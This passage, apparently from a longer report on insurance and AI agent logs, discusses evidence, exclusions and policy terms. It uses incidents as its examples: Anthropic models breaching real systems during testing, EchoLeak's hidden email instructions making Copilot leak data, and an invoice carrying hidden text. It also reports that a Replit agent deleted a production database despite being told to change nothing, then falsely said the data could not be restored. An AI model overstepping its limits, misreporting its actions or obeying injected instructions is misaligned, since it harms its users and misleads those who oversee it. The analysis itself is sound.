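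Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) gives Anthropic's explanation that a misunderstanding with a testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet. The transcripts can prove that the connection existed, but not which company should have closed it. The contract and emails between the two companies would be better evidence of that, which would matter a great deal if a victim's insurer tried to recover its payout.

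The transcripts help show what the models believed. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* reports that in one incident the model assumed the environment was a simulation, later realised that the computer it had entered had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped. A stated belief is weak evidence on its own, but here the model also changed its conduct when its stated belief changed.

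OpenAI also learned only in August that one of its agents had accessed an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026. If either company had deleted its agent logs after 30 days, it would have had nothing left to examine. Logs that nobody searches are useful only once someone has a reason to suspect a loss, and in Anthropic's case that reason came from a competitor.

### EchoLeak and the Replit deletion

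Outsiders could read the agents' reasoning in the Hugging Face case, but nobody outside Microsoft could read Copilot's in the case of EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), the Microsoft 365 Copilot exploit. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. The public advisories show that hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot leak data, but Ezell and colleagues could not determine from them why Copilot complied.

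Microsoft would hold most of the records that could answer the question, including documentation of the defences before and after the repair. A claim could still succeed without them. Under a policy that covers losses from hostile instructions, the policyholder would probably only need to show that the instructions reached the model and caused the leak.

The Replit case of July 2025 has the opposite problem, because the agent freely offered an explanation. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, which provides tools for writing and running software. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin published screenshots in which the agent admitted breaking his instruction and wrote that it had "panicked". Replit's chief executive confirmed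 the deletion, called it unacceptable and promised a review.

The screenshots and the confirmation establish that the agent deleted the data after being told not to change anything, but not why it did so. The agent generated its account of panicking after the event, and it also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. A finding of model error would require proof that the instruction was still in the model's input after a long session.

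The evidence of a configuration error is better. Replit responded by separating its customers' development databases from their live ones, which would have kept the agent's mistake away from the live records if done earlier. An insurer could conclude this without knowing anything about the model's reasoning. The amount of the loss would be harder to establish, since Lemkin recovered the data.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

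A tribunal can also decide liability without an explanation of how the model failed. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot replied that he could book at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, on another page of the site, did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

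Moffatt gave British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, which the airline's policy page contradicted. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot. It argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

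The chatbot only answered questions, so it was not an agent in the sense used for the wholesaler's system, and the tribunal handles small claims and doesn't bind other courts. Its reasoning still applies well to the wholesaler's case. The genuine supplier that never received its $240,000 only needs to prove that the wholesaler owed the money and hasn't paid, regardless of whether hidden text or a wrong limit misled the wholesaler's agent. The wholesaler's insurer needs to know which it was, because its policy may cover one cause and exclude the other. If Air Canada had claimed on a liability policy that excluded outdated data but covered errors by the chatbot, the insurer could not have determined from the tribunal's decision whether to pay.

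### The missing insurance case

No court or insurer appears to have published a decision on an insurance claim that depended on an AI agent's logs. Such claims may well exist without a published decision, because insurers settle most disputes privately, some policies require arbitration, and a court publishes its reasons only if the parties don't settle or drop the case first. The closest fraud cases, such as SJ Computers, concerned emails and human decisions.

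Incident reports are the best available substitute, but they serve a different purpose from insurance claims. OpenAI wrote its report to explain a failure and prevent another. It records that agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A proof of loss would have to show what those actions cost, using invoices for the repairs and evidence of lost business.

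Incident reports are also written without an opposing party to challenge them. OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation and decided what to redact. In litigation, a judge would settle arguments about relevance and confidentiality, and Hugging Face's insurer could question the engineers who advised against stopping the test in June. Where Wijk and colleagues write that they can't rule something out, a court would have to decide the question against whichever side had the burden of proof.

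The full findings may be harder to obtain than the published ones. OpenAI says some of its outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were retained to assist its lawyers. American companies often arrange breach investigations this way, hoping that legal privilege will protect the findings from disclosure. But in 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons.

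Public databases of AI incidents contain even less information. Ezell and colleagues found that these databases depend on news articles and voluntary submissions and don't collect activity logs. Their example is two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after it braked unexpectedly and the other after it misread a stop sign. A database could file both as collisions with the same technical cause. An insurer could use those entries to estimate how often such vehicles crash, but would need the vehicle's own records to decide either claim.

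## Logging as a term of the insurance contract

No law requires the wholesaler to keep its agent's traces for an insurer's benefit. An insurer that will need the traces after a loss has to ask the wholesaler, when it sells the policy, to keep them. It's unlikely to ask if it doesn't realise it is insuring an agent.

### Silent cover, new exclusions and a few AI policies

Trout and colleagues report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover as of March 2026. Press coverage in July presented this as a finding by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), but their report takes the figure from a fact sheet by the broker Aon. Both companies earn money when businesses buy AI cover. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell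 new products. Allianz's *AI Risk* describes losses as comparatively low so far but warns that they tend to lag behind adoption.

Most exposure is plausibly silent, since few older policies mention AI. The 90% figure is less trustworthy because, according to the same report, many insurers have no data on their AI exposure. The figure is also only a share of the total exposure, and if that total is small, 90% of it may not matter much.

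Insurers have begun to remove coverage for AI from existing policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts standard wording for American insurers. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reported that ISO was filing new general liability forms in many states, proposed to take effect on 1 January 2026. Three of the forms exclude losses from generative AI.

| Form | Losses it excludes | Where it applies |
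|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | General liability |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only, which includes defamation | General liability |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage | Products and completed work |

The second form, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), excludes from coverage injury "arising out of" generative AI. Both this form and the Insurance Services Office form for products define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, "with the ability to create content or responses". The wholesaler's agent would meet this definition because its model writes text. But these forms wouldn't affect the wholesaler's claim for its own $240,000, since general liability insurance covers claims by outsiders. They would matter if the agent emailed customers a false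 accusation against a supplier.

Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* counts 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, describes the same number of exclusion records as "in force", but a filing with a state regulator doesn't show how many customers have the exclusion in their policies. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms said he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. A lawyer interviewed for the same article knew of no leading case on how courts would interpret AI exclusions.

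Some exclusions go much further. The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) quotes one that the insurer W.R. Berkley introduced for several lines, including errors-and-omissions policies. It bars claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" AI that someone has used, deployed or developed, or is accused of having used. If the installer of the wholesaler's agent had this exclusion in its policy, the wholesaler could win its lawsuit and find that the installer's insurer would not pay. The insurer would need little forensic evidence, because everyone agrees that the installer deployed AI. Logs matter more under policies that cover some AI failures and exclude others.

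A few insurers sell policies that expressly cover AI failures. Munich Re offers up to $50 million in cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Armilla, which launched a policy through Lloyd's in 2025, offered to pay when a system performed worse than it had when first assessed, for example if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. A policyholder that hasn't kept the chatbot's answers would struggle to prove such a fall.

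The closest match to the disputed payment is an insurance policy that Cowbell plans to sell to small and medium-sized American businesses from 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that the policy is meant for cases where an AI system exceeds its authority or acts without required approval, and that it may cover misdirected transactions. The wholesaler would still have to show what approval it required. Its software required none below $250,000, but its internal rules required a manager's approval above $25,000, so the claim might depend on the history of the software's settings.

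Affirmative policies can also contain terms that a policyholder can prove it met only with a log. Bloomberg Law notes that some cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. If the provider replaces that model with a new version, the policyholder may need the version number from the trace to prove that the insured model made the payment.

### Five ways to require logs

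A policy can make logging matter in several ways, with very different penalties.

| Type of term | Example | Usual consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Application answer | "Do you keep the inputs and outputs of your AI agents?" | The insurer may cancel the policy from the start or, in England, reduce the payment |
| Warranty | The insured promises to log every payment run throughout the policy period | In England, cover stops until the insured resumes logging |
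| Condition precedent | The insurer is liable only if the insured produces the trace within 30 days | The insurer need not pay, although many American states also require harm to the insurer |
| Cooperation duty | The insured must hand over relevant records | In England, damages for provable harm; in many American states, loss of cover if the breach harmed the insurer |
| Premium credit | A discount for full logging | The insured loses the discount |

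A policyholder that gives a wrong answer in its application can lose the whole policy. In *Travelers Property Casualty Company of America v. International Control Services, Inc.* (2022), the insurer asked a federal court in Illinois to rescind a cyber policy. The policyholder, an electronics manufacturer, had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password, for administrators and remote access. After a ransomware attack, Travelers alleged that the company used it only to protect its firewall. Within two months of the lawsuit, the parties agreed to treat the policy as void, so the court never decided whether the answer was false or how much it mattered. The company lost all cover under the policy, including cover for losses unrelated to authentication.

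The wholesaler could easily make a similar mistake. Its manager might tick "yes" to a question about logging agent activity because the installer set up OpenTelemetry, without knowing that the default record omits the text. Courts usually interpret an ambiguous question against the insurer that wrote it, but the manager would be safer listing the fields the company saves and how long it keeps them.

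The UK's Insurance Act 2015 is more lenient towards honest mistakes. If the misstatement was deliberate or reckless, the insurer may avoid the policy and keep the premium. Otherwise the outcome depends on what the insurer would have done had it known the truth. If it would have refused the business, it may avoid the policy but must return the premium. If it would only have charged more, it may reduce the payment in proportion:

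payment = loss × (premium charged / premium it would have charged)

If the wholesaler paid $8,000 for cover that would have cost $10,000 without full logging, it would recover 80% of its $240,000, or $192,000.

Section 10 of the Act changed the effect of breaching a warranty. Under the old law, a breach ended the insurer's liability permanently, even if the policyholder remedied it before any loss. Now the breach suspends the insurer's liability only until it is remedied, but the insurer is also not liable for later losses "attributable to something happening" during the breach. Suppose the wholesaler stopped logging in April, the agent saved a false note about the supplier's account that month, and logging resumed in May. If the agent relied on the note to pay a fraudster in June, the insurer could argue that the loss was attributable to an event in April and refuse to pay.

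A cooperation duty requires a policyholder to hand over records, but doesn't usually require it to have created them. A premium credit for logging is the mildest option. Trout and colleagues note that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on safety reports. However, a policyholder that misdescribes its logs to get a credit runs the same risks as one that gives a false answer on its application.

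The law firm Browne Jacobson, in an article on Mondaq, suggests that insurers may come to treat monitoring of AI systems as a minimum requirement, and offer worse terms or refuse coverage to companies without it. It also expects gaps in logging to lead to coverage disputes.

### When missing logs did not cause the loss

The fraudster would have received the $240,000 whether or not the wholesaler saved the trace. It seems unfair for an insurer to refuse a claim over a missing record that could not have prevented the loss. Section 11 of the Insurance Act 2015 addresses a similar unfairness by stopping an insurer from relying on a breach if the policyholder shows that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred, in the circumstances in which it occurred.

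But section 11 applies only to terms that would tend to reduce the risk of a particular kind of loss, or of loss at a particular place or time. A term that only requires records for later investigation doesn't obviously do this. The wholesaler would first have to argue that logging reduces losses in general, perhaps because staff who read the logs catch faults early, and then show that logging could not have prevented this loss. It would be hard to argue both, because staff who read the log in February might have noticed the $250,000 limit. An insurer may therefore find a logging term easier to enforce if the term does nothing to prevent losses.

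A claim may also depend on whether logging has its own term. In *Mok Petro Energy v Argo* (2024), an English judge suggested, without having to decide the point, that a court should consider the effect of complying with the whole term, not just the part the policyholder broke. If one term required both human approval and a log of each approval, an insurer could argue that a missing log defeated the claim, because complying with the whole term would have reduced the risk. Business policyholders should ask for separate terms. They should also check whether the policy replaces sections 10 and 11 with harsher rules, which the Act permits if the wording is clear and the insurer has drawn attention to it.

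New York has a similar gap. Under its insurance law, a breach of warranty defeats a claim only if it materially increases the risk of loss. But the statute defines a warranty as a term about facts that affect that risk, so this protection may not cover a term that only requires record-keeping.

American fire insurers used comparable terms in the nineteenth century. An "iron-safe clause" required a shopkeeper to keep the accounts and the latest inventory in a fireproof safe and to produce them after a fire. Without these records, the insurer couldn't check how much stock had burned, though keeping them did nothing to prevent a fire. In *Liverpool & London & Globe Insurance Co. v. Kearney* (1901), one of a shop's owners took the books out of the safe as a fire approached, and the inventory went missing. The US Supreme Court still allowed the claim. It read the clause as excusing owners who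 couldn't produce the records, unless they had lost them through negligence or on purpose.

Under that approach, a wholesaler would keep its cover if its log server failed despite sensible backups, but might lose it if an engineer forgot to suspend automatic deletion. Missing logs can therefore defeat a claim even when they did not contribute to the loss, and the risk is greatest under a clear condition precedent in an English policy. A fairer term would let the insurer refuse only the part of a claim that it can't verify because logs are missing. If the bank's records prove the payment and the policy covers every plausible cause, the missing logs do the insurer very little harm.

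### What AIUC-1 requires

An insurer can refer to a standard instead of writing its own logging rules. AIUC publishes one for AI agents, AIUC-1, and updates it every quarter. Its requirement E015 concerns logs. The table below summarises the text in myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, a third-party copy from April 2026, so the current version may differ.

| Part of E015 | Status | What it describes |
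|---|---|---|
| E015.1 | Core | Capturing enough system activity to investigate incidents and explain behaviour, for example inputs, processing steps, outputs and metadata |
| E015.2 | Core | Storing logs with appropriate retention periods, access controls and sanitation |
| E015.3 | Supplemental | Making logs tamper-evident and independently verifiable, so that gaps and reordering are detectable |

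E015 is mandatory and checked every 12 months, but within it a company "may include" tamper protection and doesn't have to. The vendor Open Cybersecurity nevertheless summarises E015 as capturing data "with tamper-evident storage". Another vendor, Prediction Guard, describes an evidence package that proves a system operated under documented policy "at every interaction". E015 doesn't require such proof. Typical evidence for its core parts is a screenshot of the logging code, sample entries or the storage settings.

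A certificate under E015 would therefore show the wholesaler's insurer that logging existed when the auditor looked, but it wouldn't guarantee that the trace of the 2 March payment survived. E015 sets no retention period, so a company could try to justify 30 days as "appropriate". Sanitation could also remove evidence, since software that masks personal data in emails might delete the hidden line from the log.

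HITRUST, which publishes a security framework, has a more specific requirement that logs include the exact input and output, the date and time, the user account, the origin of the request and the model version. A wholesaler that met this requirement would probably have the hidden line in its log, though perhaps not the check against the payment limit. An insurer that wants to rely on a certificate should add its own list of fields and a minimum period to the policy.

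### An exclusion for failures of the upstream model

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of the upstream foundation model, the general-purpose model that a provider supplies to many businesses. Their examples are hallucinations (false statements that a model generates), outages and systemic defects. Three providers account for over 80% of business use through APIs, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once. No single policyholder can prevent such a defect, and an insurer may not have enough capital to pay all the claims.

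The exclusion is easy to write but hard to apply. Suppose that the wholesaler's invoice had contained no hidden text, and that the agent had simply written that the new bank details were verified and then paid. The policy covers the agent's mistakes but excludes failures of the upstream model. The false statement came from the model, but the reason for it could lie in the model or in the software and instructions around it. An adjuster would need to distinguish between situations like these:

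| What happened | Record that would show it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The model had the call-back rule and all the facts, and makes the same mistake without the scaffolding | Complete input, output and model version | Excluded |
| The scaffolding cut the call-back rule from a long prompt | Complete input and the original system prompt | Covered |
| A search tool returned a verification note about another supplier | Retrieved text | Covered |
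| The system prompt told the agent never to delay a payment | System prompt in force that day | Probably covered |
| Nobody knows, because only model names and token counts survive | None | Covered, unless the insurer has other proof |

The last result follows because an insurer that relies on an exclusion normally has to prove that it applies, so here the insurer needs the logs more than the wholesaler does. The insurer could shift the burden of proof by moving the restriction into the main promise, so that the policy covers only losses that the policyholder proves came from its own software and settings. That wording is risky for a policyholder with poor records.

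Good logs don't solve every difficulty. All language models sometimes make false statements, and developers are supposed to add checks that catch them. If the model invented the verification and the scaffolding lacked a check, both failures may be proximate causes. Under *Wayne Tank*, the insurer would then owe nothing, because the policy excludes one of them. Almost every agent mistake involves some faulty model output, so a broad exclusion could remove most of the cover the policyholder thought it had bought.

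The broad version also goes beyond its purpose, because one false statement about one invoice couldn't bankrupt an insurer. A narrower exclusion could apply only when the same defect in the same model version harms many customers within a set period. The insurer would then have to gather evidence from the provider and other policyholders, which is reasonable because the wholesaler can't know whether other companies had the same problem.

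The number of losses can also depend on what is in the logs. Many policies treat related errors as a single loss, and Trout and colleagues suggest specifying what makes AI errors related, such as a bad dataset that caused several hallucinations. Suppose the agent pays three false invoices of $240,000, $80,000 and $60,000, under a policy with a $25,000 retention and a $100,000 limit for each loss. If these are three losses, the insurer pays $100,000, $55,000 and $35,000, or $190,000 in total. If a trace shows that the same false note in the agent's memory led to all three payments, they may count as one loss, in which case the insurer pays $100,000.

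### Evidence against the policyholder

The most serious objection to logging terms is that they make companies create evidence against themselves. The wholesaler's trace would prove that somebody entered the wrong limit, and older traces might show managers approving payments within seconds. The insurer could use these traces to dispute the claim, and the unpaid supplier or the wholesaler's shareholders could demand them in a lawsuit.

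One reason for a company to keep logs is that without them it struggles to prove its own claim, or to show that an installer or provider was at fault. That won't reassure a company that suspects its controls are poor. An insurer could make full logging more attractive by promising not to refuse a claim because the logs reveal carelessness, as long as the policyholder was honest in its application. Many policies cover careless mistakes anyway, so the promise might cost the insurer little.

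Lawyers may also restrict what investigators write down. Trout and colleagues point to evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress forensic findings to avoid creating proof of negligence. *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020) helps explain this caution. Capital One already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant before its 2019 breach. Afterwards, the bank's outside lawyers signed a new agreement with Mandiant for essentially the same work under their direction. The court still ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers suing it, partly because the bank had shared the report with about fifty employees, four regulators and an accounting firm.

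A forensic report that an insurance policy requires looks even harder to protect from disclosure in a lawsuit, because the wholesaler would need it to get its claim paid whether or not anyone sued. A requirement meant to improve investigations could therefore encourage lawyers to keep the reports vague.

Companies can reduce this problem by running two investigations. After its 2013 breach, the retailer Target had one team investigate for business purposes and another help its lawyers, and in 2015 a federal court largely protected the second team's work from disclosure. The wholesaler could give its insurer a factual account of the run and leave questions of fault to its lawyers. Legal privilege doesn't protect the underlying logs, so a vague report hides little from an opponent with its own expert. Trout and colleagues also want governments to adjust liability and disclosure rules so that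 companies have less reason to hide findings, but this hasn't happened yet.

### Cost and access

A full forensic investigation would be expensive for a small firm. Storing an invoice agent's logs is cheap, but someone has to configure and maintain the logging and pay an expert after a loss. A $60,000 investigation would use up a quarter of the wholesaler's $240,000 and would not be worth doing for a $15,000 claim.

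Trout and colleagues propose that insurers encourage or require structured reports only for major claims. The reports would use a standard set of headings, including system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Trout and colleagues accept that few claims will justify the most thorough tests, but they want the records needed for those tests to be available. They don't define a major claim, so each policy should state the amount above which a claim counts as major. The policy should also state who pays for the report. It would be sensible for the insurer to pay, because it can use the findings to price other policies. The firm that supplies the agent can build in the logging once for all its customers, which should cost less than leaving each small business to do it.

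Insurers would also learn a lot about how their customers operate. Trout and colleagues hope that model providers will share data on which model versions a customer uses, whether it has switched off content filters, how it structures its system prompts, and whether its outputs are moving into new areas such as financial advice. The wholesaler might not want its insurer to know all this before a renewal, and its suppliers and employees haven't agreed to the disclosure.

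Insurers don't need most of this information to settle a claim. A policy could give the insurer totals and test results during the year, and let an independent expert read the full text only after a loss, for the disputed run and a sample of similar ones. An insurer that insists on more may also weaken its own position, because under the Insurance Act 2015 a policyholder doesn't generally have to disclose what its insurer already knows. If the insurer's monitoring screen had displayed the $250,000 limit for six months and it renewed the policy anyway, it would have little basis for complaining that the wholesaler had concealed the setting.
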